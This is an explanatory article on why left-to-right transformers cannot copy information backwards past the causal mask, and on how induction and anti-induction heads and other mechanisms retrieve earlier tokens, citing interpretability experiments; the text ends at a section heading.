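# Retrieving earlier tokens in left-to-right transformers: why information cannot be copied backwards and what models do instead

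## How information moves between positions in a left-to-right transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes all the items of a sequence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses it. The original design had an encoder, in which every word of the source sentence could use information from every other word, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from left to right. Most language models since then keep only the decoder. Given the beginning of a text, such a model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

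Much of a language model's work is finding something in the text it has been processing. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The next word should be "Ann", but the only clue is "pie", which comes after her name. A left-to-right transformer cannot go back and add "pie" to what it computed at "Ann", because later words cannot alter the computation at earlier ones. Models still often answer such questions correctly, so they must find the name some other way.

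### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A position is one place in the token sequence. If each word and each mark counts as one token, the example fills twelve positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
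| Token | Pete | loves | jam | , | Ann | loves | pie | . | Who | loves | pie | ? |

The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. This vector has 512 numbers in the original transformer and tens of thousands in some large models. At the start, it encodes which token is at that position. Depending on the design, the model encodes the position's number either in this initial vector or in the attention step below.

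The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the effect of one layer as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward part, a small network that transforms one vector at a time. Each layer only adds to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore call the running sum at a position its residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: one layer writes into some of its dimensions, and the information stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it. The stream at one position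 can also hold information about tokens elsewhere in the text, so the vector at "pie" may come to contain a trace of "Ann".

The feed-forward part computes $m_i^{\ell}$ from position $i$ alone, so attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Without attention, a model could only predict each token from the one just before it, such as guessing "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair is common. In the example, the model predicts token 13 from the top-layer vector at position 12, so attention has to bring the name "Ann" there from an earlier position.

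### Attention and the causal mask

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results together. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get an attention query, an attention key and an attention value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

A position searches with its attention query. Other positions find it by its attention key, and it hands over its attention value. To see how well position $j$ matches the search from position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. It then converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted sum of the attention values:

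$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{r} \exp(s_{ir})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

$d$ is the length of an attention key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A final matrix maps $o_i$ to the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. For all positions together, the head computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d} + M)\,V$.

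The term $M$ is the causal mask:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Vaswani and colleagues put the causal mask into the decoder to "prevent leftward information flow". The mask acts before the softmax, so later tokens contribute no content and do not dilute the weights of the others. Suppose the text is "Ann loves pie" and a head at "loves" computes scores of 1 for "Ann", 1 for "loves" and 5 for "pie". Without the mask, "pie" would receive about 96 percent of the weight. The mask replaces the 5 with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so "Ann" and "loves" get half the weight each. The result would be the same if the score for "pie" were 50 or −3.

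Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's attention weights determine which position it copies from, while its attention values separately determine what it copies. A head can therefore find a position using one piece of information and copy a different piece from it, as answering a question requires.

### Why the vector at a position ignores everything after it

The mask prevents information from moving leftwards within a single layer. A short proof shows that information also cannot move leftwards over a model's dozens of layers by passing through a third position.

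*Claim.* If two texts have the same first $i$ tokens, a given model computes the same vectors at positions 1 to $i$ for both texts at every layer.

*Proof.* The argument goes by induction over layers. Before the first layer, the vector at a position $j \le i$ depends only on the token at $j$ and on the number $j$, and the two texts agree on both. Now suppose that the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ agree after layer $\ell-1$, and take any position $j \le i$. Its attention query comes from its own vector. The attention keys and values that it can use come from positions 1 to $j$, since the mask gives all others a weight of exactly zero. Every one of these ingredients agrees between the two texts, so $a_j^{\ell}$ agrees as well. The feed-forward part takes its input from position $j$ alone, so $m_j^{\ell}$ agrees, and so does the sum $x_j^{\ell}$. The same step then applies to the next layer,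 up to the top. ∎

The induction has to cover all positions from 1 to $i$, because position $i$ reads from them. The mask applies to each of them too, so information from positions after $i$ cannot reach position $i$ through them.

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove the single-layer step as a lemma. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, applies the induction to attention keys and values and states that it requires a causal mask, position encodings that depend only on the position's number, and deterministic computation. The induction fails for models with two-way attention.

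Pustovit checked whether software matches the mathematics in practice. He ran a model on reference passages alone, stored the attention keys and values, and then fed in the question. For comparison, he ran the model on the passages and question together. The answers were identical on all 700 questions, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. In a follow-up test that added passages step by step, one of eight accuracy comparisons differed by one percentage point, which he attributes to noise. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, made a similar comparison and found that all 24 generated tokens matched. The raw scores behind the predictions differed by at most 0.02, which is consistent with floating-point rounding.

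Changing or removing an earlier token can change the vector at every later position. When Pustovit left out the formatting tokens that normally open a chat prompt, accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 5.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

### What the position of "Ann" can and cannot hold

At every layer, the vector at position 5 depends only on "Pete loves jam, Ann". It stays exactly the same if the "loves" after "Ann" becomes "hates", if "pie" becomes "tea", or if the text ends after "Ann".

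That vector can still record that the name is Ann, that hers is the second name in the list, and that somebody called Pete loves jam. It can also hold a guess about what comes next. If an earlier sentence had mentioned Ann's bakery, the vector at "Ann" might already encode pie as likely. But the vector would be the same if the text went on to say that Ann loves tea, so it can't record what the text later says about her.

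The query entity is the item named in the question, here "pie". The target is the token the model must return, here "Ann". Items bound together in one clause, such as Ann and pie, form an entity group. Retrieval is leftward when the target comes before the query entity's mention in the text, and rightward when it comes after.

Rightward retrieval is easy. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the target "pie" is at position 7, after "Ann". A head in an early layer can copy "Ann" into the residual stream at position 7. A later head at the final position can then use "Ann" as its query, attend to position 7 and retrieve "pie". For the leftward question "Who loves pie?", the same method would require a copy of "pie" at position 5, but the mask prevents position 5 from attending to later positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example "Tim loves tea", where "tea" cannot be copied back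 into the residual stream of "Tim", so a model has to answer "Who loves tea?" another way.

The same difficulty arises outside lists of names and foods. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites the sentence "the old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The words that reveal this come after "man", so they cannot affect the vector there.

### Why models are built this way

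One reason for the mask is how language models are trained. They learn by predicting the next token at every position in a text. The mask lets a model train on all these predictions in a single pass, because no position has access to the token it must predict. If position 5 could attend to position 6, the model could copy the answer. *Beyond Language* (2024), which applies transformers to problems in engineering physics, calls this "cheating" and presents the mask as the solution.

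The transformer was originally designed for speed. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one token at a time, so the number of consecutive steps grew with the length of the text, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in twelve hours on eight GPUs.

A transformer can predict next tokens without the mask, but it then needs a separate pass for each prefix of the text. Attention over $t$ tokens takes compute proportional to $t^2$, so processing every prefix of a text of length $L$ takes compute proportional to $L^3$. Song and colleagues identify this cubic growth as the obstacle to scaling up models that recompute everything at each step.

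The other reason is generation. The model first processes the prompt in one pass and stores the attention keys and values of every position in the KV cache. For each new token, it computes one more attention query, key and value and adds the key and value to the cache. *DropKV* (2026) gives formulas for both phases. This works only because of the invariance just proved, so the attention key at "Ann" does not change when the thirteenth token arrives. The model does not cache queries because each is used only once, at its own position, whereas every later position may need the keys and values.

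Reusing stored keys and values saves a lot of time. On a laptop chip, Zhang measured 14.7 seconds for Qwen3-4B to process a text of 3,774 tokens from scratch and 0.3 seconds for one further step with reuse, a ratio of about 50. For a text of 255 tokens, the ratio was just under 9.

Providers also reuse the stored vectors across separate requests. Two requests can share vectors only for the run of identical tokens at their start, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, because a difference anywhere in the text can alter every vector after it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists discounts of up to 95 percent on reused input and advises customers to put timestamps and other changing material at the end of a prompt. A model that could write "pie" back onto "Ann" would lose much of this reuse, because it would have to revise the stored vectors at position 5 whenever new information about Ann appeared,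 and then recompute everything computed from them.

### Three meanings of "backwards"

People describe several different operations as going backwards, and the mask forbids only one of them.

Within a pass, the causal mask prevents every layer from making a backward copy, which would move information from a later position to an earlier one, such as "pie" from position 7 to position 5. If the text repeats the sentence, the second "Ann" can use information from the first "pie" because it comes later, but the vector at the first "Ann" doesn't change.

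A left-to-right transformer can retrieve a token that stands to the left of the matching word. Position 12 comes after both "Ann" and "pie", so it can attend to either. When it attends to position 5, the name moves forwards from position 5 to position 12. The usual phrase, that attention "looks back", can be confusing because the search runs from right to left while the information flows from left to right. The final position can read the name at position 5 as easily as any other token, but identifying position 5 as the right place to read is hard because nothing there mentions pie.

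A left-to-right transformer can also write a sequence in reverse. To turn "A B C D" into "D C B A", it produces each letter at or after the end of the input, where it can attend to all four original letters in any order. Alur and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, a simplified transformer with two attention layers can restore the original order of a shuffled sequence, given a description of the shuffle and enough blank positions at the end. Reversal is one of the shuffles covered. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find them.

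### Two ways to find out what a model does

The mask rules out some ways of moving information between positions but allows several others. To learn which of these a trained model uses, researchers interfere with its computation and observe the output. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of interference.

An interchange intervention replaces an activation (a vector inside the model) in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal definition. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used the method on short texts, one of which places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They ran the model on this text and on a second text with other people and countries, with, say, Italy in place of France. They then replaced the vectors at "France" with those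 from "Italy", froze the vectors at the text's other positions so that the change couldn't spread to later ones, and asked which city Alice lives in. In LLaMA-30B the answer followed the substituted country, so here the model would place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. The model therefore takes the city from the vectors at the country's position.

The result of a single swap can have more than one explanation. For example, experimenters might copy the vector at position 12 from a run that ends in "Who loves jam?" into a run that ends in "Who loves pie?" and see the output change from "Ann" to "Pete". The vector may have carried the name "Pete", the word "jam", or the information that the answer is in the first entity group. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters choose pairs of inputs for which each one predicts a different output.

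In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) transplanted the last position's vector from one story to another in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 pairs of stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In their example, the right answer was "coffee" for one story and "tea" for the other. When they transplanted the vector from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story. Tea was the first drink in the tea story, so at those middle layers the vector held a reference to the first drink but not yet its name.

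If two texts differ only after "Ann", the mask makes their vectors at "Ann" identical, so swapping those vectors has no effect.

In attention knockout, researchers block one position from attending to another and measure how the model's prediction changes. Geva and colleagues introduced the method. They extended the mask by setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head for a chosen pair of positions and a chosen range of layers. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked at earlier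 layers. Information about the relation thus reached the last position before information about the subject did.

A knockout that makes the model answer incorrectly shows that the direct link mattered at those layers, but not what information passed along it. A knockout that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret, because the information may have taken another route. If position 12 can no longer attend to position 5 and the model still answers "Ann", the name may have reached position 12 from position 6 or 7, where an earlier layer had already copied it. To rule that out, an experimenter has to block those routes too.

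## Finding what came next, and why the same method fails for what came before

The mask still lets a model find what came after an earlier token. In the simplest case, token B directly follows token A, A appears again later, and the model predicts B. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic established how this works. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that small two-layer transformers do it with a pair of attention heads, one in each layer, and named the head in the later layer an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and defined the head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, knowing which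 words usually go together doesn't help.

### The circuit step by step

Suppose a text is a start marker followed by "Pete jam Ann pie Ann". The next token should be "pie". Each word has a vector $t$ with a single 1, so "Pete" is (1,0,0,0), "jam" is (0,1,0,0), "Ann" is (0,0,1,0) and "pie" is (0,0,0,1). The start marker's vector is all zeros.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. It attends by position alone, from every position to the one before it, and copies the token it finds there into an unused part of the residual stream. After this layer, position $j$ holds

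$$x_j^{1} = (t_j,\; t_{j-1})$$

so position 5 holds "pie" as its own token and "Ann" as a carried token.

The induction head sits in the second layer. It makes its attention query from a position's own token, its attention key from the carried token, and its attention value from the own token again. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \beta\,(t_i \cdot t_{j-1})$$

where $\beta$ is a strength that the model learns in training. The score is $\beta$ if the token before $j$ is the same as the token at $i$, and zero otherwise. With $\beta = 5$, the final "Ann" distributes its attention like this:

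| Position | Own token | Carried token | Score from position 6 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | Pete | start marker | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | jam | Pete | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | Ann | jam | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | pie | Ann | 5 | 96.7% |
| 6 | Ann | pie | 0 | 0.7% |

The head therefore copies almost nothing but "pie". In this circuit, the "Ann" carried to position 5 is an address, a label stored where the information is, and "pie" is the payload.

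Splitting the vector into halves is a simplification. An ordinary transformer adds the carried token to the same vector as the position's own token, but in different directions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a standard two-layer model with one head per layer and could still read the steps off its weights. The first layer matched each position with the one before it, and the second matched the current token with what the first layer had fetched.

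An address can also contain more than one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer circuit with several copying heads in its first layer can compare several preceding tokens at once. Each matching token multiplies an earlier position's attention weight, so even a partial match raises that weight, by an amount that depends on the learned strengths. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ to 2 would cut the share of "pie" to 60 percent and spread the rest over positions that do not match at all.

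### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the attention key at "pie" depends only on the word "pie" and its position number. Muşat and colleagues point out that this key has nothing in common with the final "Ann". A head could learn from training data that "pie" often follows "Ann", but it could not detect that "pie" followed "Ann" in this text.

A one-layer model can get round this only by growing with the length of the text. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) measure size as $hmp$, the product of the number of heads $h$, the vector length $m$ and the bits of precision $p$. They prove that for one layer, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the text length $n$. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

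Their proof turns the model into a conversation. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$. Alice may send one message, after which Bob must name her bit number $i^*$. She doesn't know his number, so her message needs at least $k$ bits. Now they write a sequence together:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \text{?}$$

Bob fills in the $e$ tokens, with a question mark at $e_{i^*}$ and zeros elsewhere. A model that solves the induction task must return $f_{i^*}$ at the end, because that token followed the earlier question mark. In a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's tokens do not depend on Bob's tokens. She can therefore add up her tokens' contribution to each head and send him the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Bob adds his own tokens' contribution and gets the answer. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ must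 be at least proportional to $k$. This argument does not work for two layers, because after the first one the key at $f_{i^*}$ can depend on Bob's question mark.

Olsson and colleagues approached the same point by experiment. They altered the architecture so that every attention key was a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

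Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Deeper models suddenly get better at using earlier text during training, but ordinary one-layer models never did. With mixed keys, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier in training than they had with ordinary keys. We would expect this if the extra layer serves to get the preceding token into the key. However, the measure was broad, since it only compared how well the model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th.

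### How trained models build the address

Removing the previous-token heads should disable the circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight such heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05 percent to zero, while accuracy was 4.40 percent after removing comparable random heads. This fits the prediction, but accuracy was already so low that it could not fall far.

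Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. They divide the circuit into carrying (the preceding token moves into the position of the value), matching and copying. Most of their models are hybrids, in which recurrent or short-range layers alternate with full attention layers, so carrying and matching happen in different, identifiable places. They first disrupted the carrying step, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a distractor. They then restored only the attention key at the position of the value. In Qwen3.5-4B, over 200 pairs of prompts, the disruption lowered the preference by 1.44 and restoring the key brought back 1.42. In six other settings, restoring the key recovered between 83 and about 100 percent of the loss. Restoring the attention value or query at that position, or a key at some other position,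 helped far less. So the later layer depends on the carrying step almost entirely through that key.

The preceding token is sometimes not enough. In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", "chose" comes before both cities, so the address at "Oslo" has to include information from "Anna". Cheng and colleagues found that models can do this by relay. One layer moves information from "Anna" to "chose", and the next moves it to "Oslo". When they blocked the second transfer, repairing the first helped little. They also tested the relay's range in a model with three local layers, each able to attend only one position back. A token three places before the value affected the address, but one four places before it had no effect within those layers.

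The circuit works regardless of what the tokens mean. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 million words of English, discarded the vocabulary and its vectors, and trained the remaining weights on new English text with a new vocabulary. These models learned faster than models that started from random weights. The researchers then built an induction circuit by hand inside a random model. After 30 million words, this model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the pretrained models and 88.4 for the random ones. A few heads that match any token with any earlier copy of itself therefore accounted for the pretrained models' whole advantage at that stage. The advantage faded as the random models formed their own circuits.

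### From neighbouring tokens to entities

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", the query entity "Ann" comes two places before the target "pie". The circuit only has to copy from further back, so that the address at "pie" contains "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by such an address the lexical mechanism. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) classifies it as semantic retrieval because it depends on which entity the question is about, not on where that entity appears in the list.

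To check that the address lies at the target's position, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used texts such as "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?" They took the vectors at "A" and "Q" from a second text, in which the pen and the ball had changed places but the letters had not, and inserted them at the same letters in the first text. If the vector at a letter contains the name of its object, the model should now answer "A". Gemma 2 2B did so when they replaced the vectors in layers 12 to 19.

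Attention knockouts show that the search term comes from the object's name in the question. Blocking the last position from attending to that name in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Also blocking the token after the name from attending to it cut accuracy to 6 percent. But when the name itself was blocked from attending to any of the entities in the earlier text, at every layer, accuracy was still 90 percent. The word "ball" in the question can evidently serve as a search term with very little information from the earlier text.

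Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, present a method for isolating such labels inside attention queries and keys. They trained a single head to find a payload by matching two labels, then swapped both labels between two keys without moving the payloads. All the attention moved from one position to the other. They used the same method to find features that bind entities together in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

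### Turning the question round

For "Who loves pie?", the address at "Ann" would have to contain "pie", but the mask prevents this because "pie" comes later. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call the lexical mechanism impossible when the query entity comes after the target.

A search for "pie" would return a full stop rather than nothing, because an ordinary induction head attends to the position after the earlier "pie". "Who loves jam?" is a worse case because the search could return the wrong name. The word "jam" comes before "Ann", so an early layer can carry it into Ann's position. A search for a name labelled "jam" could then return Ann instead of Pete, the right answer.

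A pair of texts shows exactly what the mask rules out:

- Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?
- Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie. Who loves pie?

The answer is "Ann" for one text and "Pete" for the other. The attention key at "Ann" is the same in both, because the texts are identical up to that point. The key at "Pete" can differ, but only because Ann's food comes before it. If the attention query at the last position contained only the word "pie", the score for "Ann" would be the same in both texts. For that score to change with the answer, the query must also contain something the model worked out from the text.

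Let $a$ be the position of the query entity in the text and $b$ the position of the target. Lexical retrieval at the target's own position requires the attention key $k_b$ to depend on the token at $a$, which a causal mask allows only if $a < b$.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text and have no causal mask, so they can attend in both directions. In every training run, the first layer acquired one dominant head that attends from a blank to its left neighbour and another that attends to its right neighbour. Removing either one damaged induction far more than removing any other head in that layer. These models also have a different training task from left-to-right transformers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask. It does show that attention heads readily learn to fetch the following token when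 the architecture permits it.

### A test with three items

The rule has a middle case when items come in groups of three. In one task from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, each clause has the form "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question mentions two of the items and asks for the third. If the target is "piano", both other items come before it and can form part of its address. If the target is "rock", only "John" can, which is still enough to find it because no name occurs twice in the list. If the target is "John", neither item in the question can be part of its address, because both come after it. The lexical mechanism should therefore matter most for the last item, less for the middle one and hardly at all for the first.

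To measure this, the researchers ran interchange interventions at the last position of Gemma 2 2B, on lists of 20 such groups for which each retrieval mechanism predicts a different answer. They then fitted a formula that predicts the model's output probabilities by adding up one term for each mechanism, and refitted it without the lexical term. A similarity of 1 means that the formula reproduces the probabilities exactly:

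| Target | Items in the question that precede it | Similarity with the full formula | Without the lexical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (John) | none | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Middle (rock) | John | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Last (piano) | John, rock | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The order matches the rule's prediction. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern on this task, with losses of 0.01, 0.07 and 0.14. These figures measure how much the lexical term helps explain the output, not where the address is stored, so they are less direct evidence for the rule than the box experiment is for the existence of the address. But the near-zero loss for the first item would be hard to explain if models could label a name with what comes after it.

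### What the mask leaves open

A model can still answer "Who loves pie?" without using "pie" to search for "Ann". One way is to fetch the answer from the later token. Position 7, which holds "pie", can also store a copy of "Ann", so the last position can search for "pie" and retrieve "Ann" from there. An anti-induction head, which returns the token that preceded an earlier occurrence of the current one, can work this way.

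Another way is to give both tokens a label that does not depend on what comes later, such as their group's number. "Ann" is already the second name when the model reaches it, and "pie" is the second food. The last position can find the number at "pie" and then look for the name with the same number. Some researchers call this kind of label an ordering ID.

The label can also come from "Ann" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the reflexive mechanism. "Pie" receives a pointer that originates at "Ann", the question copies it from "pie", and the last position uses it to retrieve her name.

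## Carrying the answer forward to the token that follows it

A model can answer "Who loves pie?" by storing "Ann" at the position of "pie", where an anti-induction head can fetch the name when "pie" appears again. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compares leftward and rightward retrieval on matched tasks, first in theory and then in pretrained and fine-tuned models.

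### The circuit step by step

Suppose a text is a start marker followed by "Pete jam Ann pie # pie", where # is a separator, and the task is to return the token before the first "pie". As in the induction circuit, a previous-token head in the first layer copies each token into the next position. Position 5 then holds "pie" as its own token and "Ann" as a carried token.

The two circuits differ only in how the second layer uses these parts:

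| | Induction head | Anti-induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query comes from | own token | own token |
| Attention key comes from | carried token | own token |
| Attention value comes from | own token | carried token |
| Token returned | the one after the match | the one before the match |

For the anti-induction head, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \beta\,(t_i \cdot t_j)$$

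and the attention value at $j$ is $t_{j-1}$. The final "pie" at position 7 matches the "pie" at position 5 and copies "Ann" from there. In this circuit "pie" is the address and "Ann" is the payload.

The final "pie" also matches itself. With $\beta = 5$, positions 5 and 7 would each get 49 percent of the attention, and about half of the output would be the separator, the token carried into position 7. An induction head avoids this because its attention key comes from the carried token. An anti-induction head can avoid it by using position information to lower the score of its own position. If that reduces the attention on position 7 to zero, position 5 gets 96.7 percent.

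The circuit needs two layers, though for a different reason than induction does. A single layer could match "pie" with "pie", since the match only compares the two positions' own tokens. But in the first layer, the attention value at position 5 depends only on "pie" and its position, so the head would attend to position 5 and could not copy a name from it.

The first layer copies "Ann" from position 4 to position 5, and the second copies it from position 5 to position 7. Both copies go forwards, so the model can retrieve an earlier token without copying anything backwards, and the vector at "Ann" doesn't need to contain any information about pie.

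In "Ann loves pie", the name has to reach "pie" either through a head that copies it from two tokens back or by being copied to "loves" and then to "pie". The model also has to store the name at "pie" regardless of what the question will be, because the question comes later.

### Ten tasks on random strings

Veitsman and colleagues built six retrieval tasks and four copying tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and then a query character, and must return a neighbour of that character in the string. In the copying tasks, it must write out the whole string, forwards or in reverse. These are examples from their data:

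| Task | Input | Leftward or reversed answer | Rightward or forward answer | Expressible in C-RASP[pos] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the only match | ns0w6up9v8, query u | 6 | p | yes |
| Neighbour of the first match | c8r5r5r3r6r0, query r | 8 | 5 | yes |
| Neighbour of the last match | c8r5r5r3r6r0, query r | 6 | 0 | no |
| Copy, no repeated characters | Syb5DEHihO | OhiHED5byS | Syb5DEHihO | yes |
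| Copy, with repeats | 525671167 | 761176525 | 525671167 | no |

Copying a string without repeats amounts to retrieving one neighbour after another. In the reversed example, after the model writes "O", it finds the "O" in the input, reads the "h" before it, writes "h", and then repeats the process with "h".

### What the theorem covers

C-RASP[pos], in the last column, is a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute on texts of any length. A program runs at every position of a text at once. It can check which symbol stands at a position or a fixed distance before it, count the earlier positions for which some statement is true, and add, subtract and compare those counts. It can also test simple periodic properties of a position, such as whether its number is even. The language has no operation for jumping to an arbitrary position.

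The language matters because of a result that Huang and colleagues proved and Veitsman and colleagues build on. If a program in the language exists for a task, then under an idealised model of training, a left-to-right transformer that learns the task on short texts also performs it correctly on longer ones. The proof covers models with absolute position encodings, where each position number has its own vector, and models with no position encodings. The evidence for the converse, that models fail on longer texts when no such program exists, is experimental.

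For a query character that occurs once in the string, the program has three steps:

1. At each position, record which symbol comes immediately before.
2. For every pair of symbols $a$ and $b$, record whether $b$ has occurred directly after $a$.
3. Take the query character $\sigma$. For the right neighbour, return the $a$ for which the pair $\sigma a$ has occurred. For the left neighbour, return the $a$ for which $a\sigma$ has occurred.

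The first step acts as a previous-token head. The two directions share the first two steps and differ only in the order of two symbols in the third. Veitsman and colleagues prove that in each of the five pairs of tasks, either both directions have a program or neither does.

The difference between first and last matches depends more on the mask. A position can compute whether it holds the first "r" by counting the earlier ones, but not whether it holds the last, because that depends on later tokens. The final position has access to the whole string, but it would have to pick out the latest of several matches at any distance, which C-RASP[pos] cannot do. The proof reduces the task to a pattern-recognition problem that Huang and colleagues had already shown cannot be expressed in the language.

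To check the theory, Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. They searched over model sizes and chose the simplest among the best performers. For both the left and right single-match tasks, the chosen model had two layers, four heads and vectors of 64 numbers. Models with absolute position encodings generalised to longer strings on exactly the tasks that have programs.

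Models with rotary encodings, which many current models use to represent relative distance, learned single retrievals that generalised perfectly. When trained directly on copying strings without repeats, however, they did not generalise perfectly in either direction. Applying the single-retrieval models repeatedly did produce correct copies, so suitable weights exist even though training on the full task did not produce them.

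### Pretrained models are better at finding what comes after

If left and right are equally hard in principle, we might expect a large pretrained model to do both equally well. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They used strings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 characters, with 1,500 strings per length for each of three random seeds. They put spaces between the characters so that each became a single token.

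Every model did better on the rightward or forward version of a task than on its mirror image, at every length and with every prompt template. The gap was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but it was still pronounced in all of them.

The design rules out some simple explanations for the gap. Within each group of retrieval tasks, the leftward and rightward versions used the same strings, so neither direction had easier ones. The researchers also tried 20 prompt templates for retrieval, some with a formal definition and a worked example, and others with only input-output pairs from which the model had to infer the task. The gap appeared even with only the pairs, so the models were not simply misreading words like "left" or "backwards".

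The theory did not predict which tasks would be hard for the pretrained models. They copied strings with repeated characters forwards almost perfectly, although no C-RASP[pos] program exists for that task. They did poorly at finding the neighbour of the first of several matches, for which a program does exist. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about generalising beyond the lengths seen in training, and 50 characters is short for these models. So the models' results depended heavily on what they had already learned to do.

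The researchers also looked for the gap in a more practical task. Git, a program that tracks versions of software, logs changes with the newest first. Undoing a series of changes requires the same order, while applying them to another version requires the oldest first. The test logs contained 10 to 25 invented changes, each with a random seven-character identifier and a short message. The Llama models listed the changes in the original order almost perfectly but were less accurate in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10 percent or less even on logs of five changes, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

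Reversing the order of lines in a log mixes both kinds of copying. Within a line, the model copies forwards as usual. At the end of the line, an induction head would continue with the line below, but the correct continuation is the line above. A failure could therefore come from a strong tendency to copy forwards or from a weak ability to look up what came before.

Instruction-tuned models tended to write programs to do the retrieval and copying tasks, so the researchers had to tell them not to. Someone who uses such a model with a code interpreter might never notice the gap.

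### Fine-tuning removes the gap

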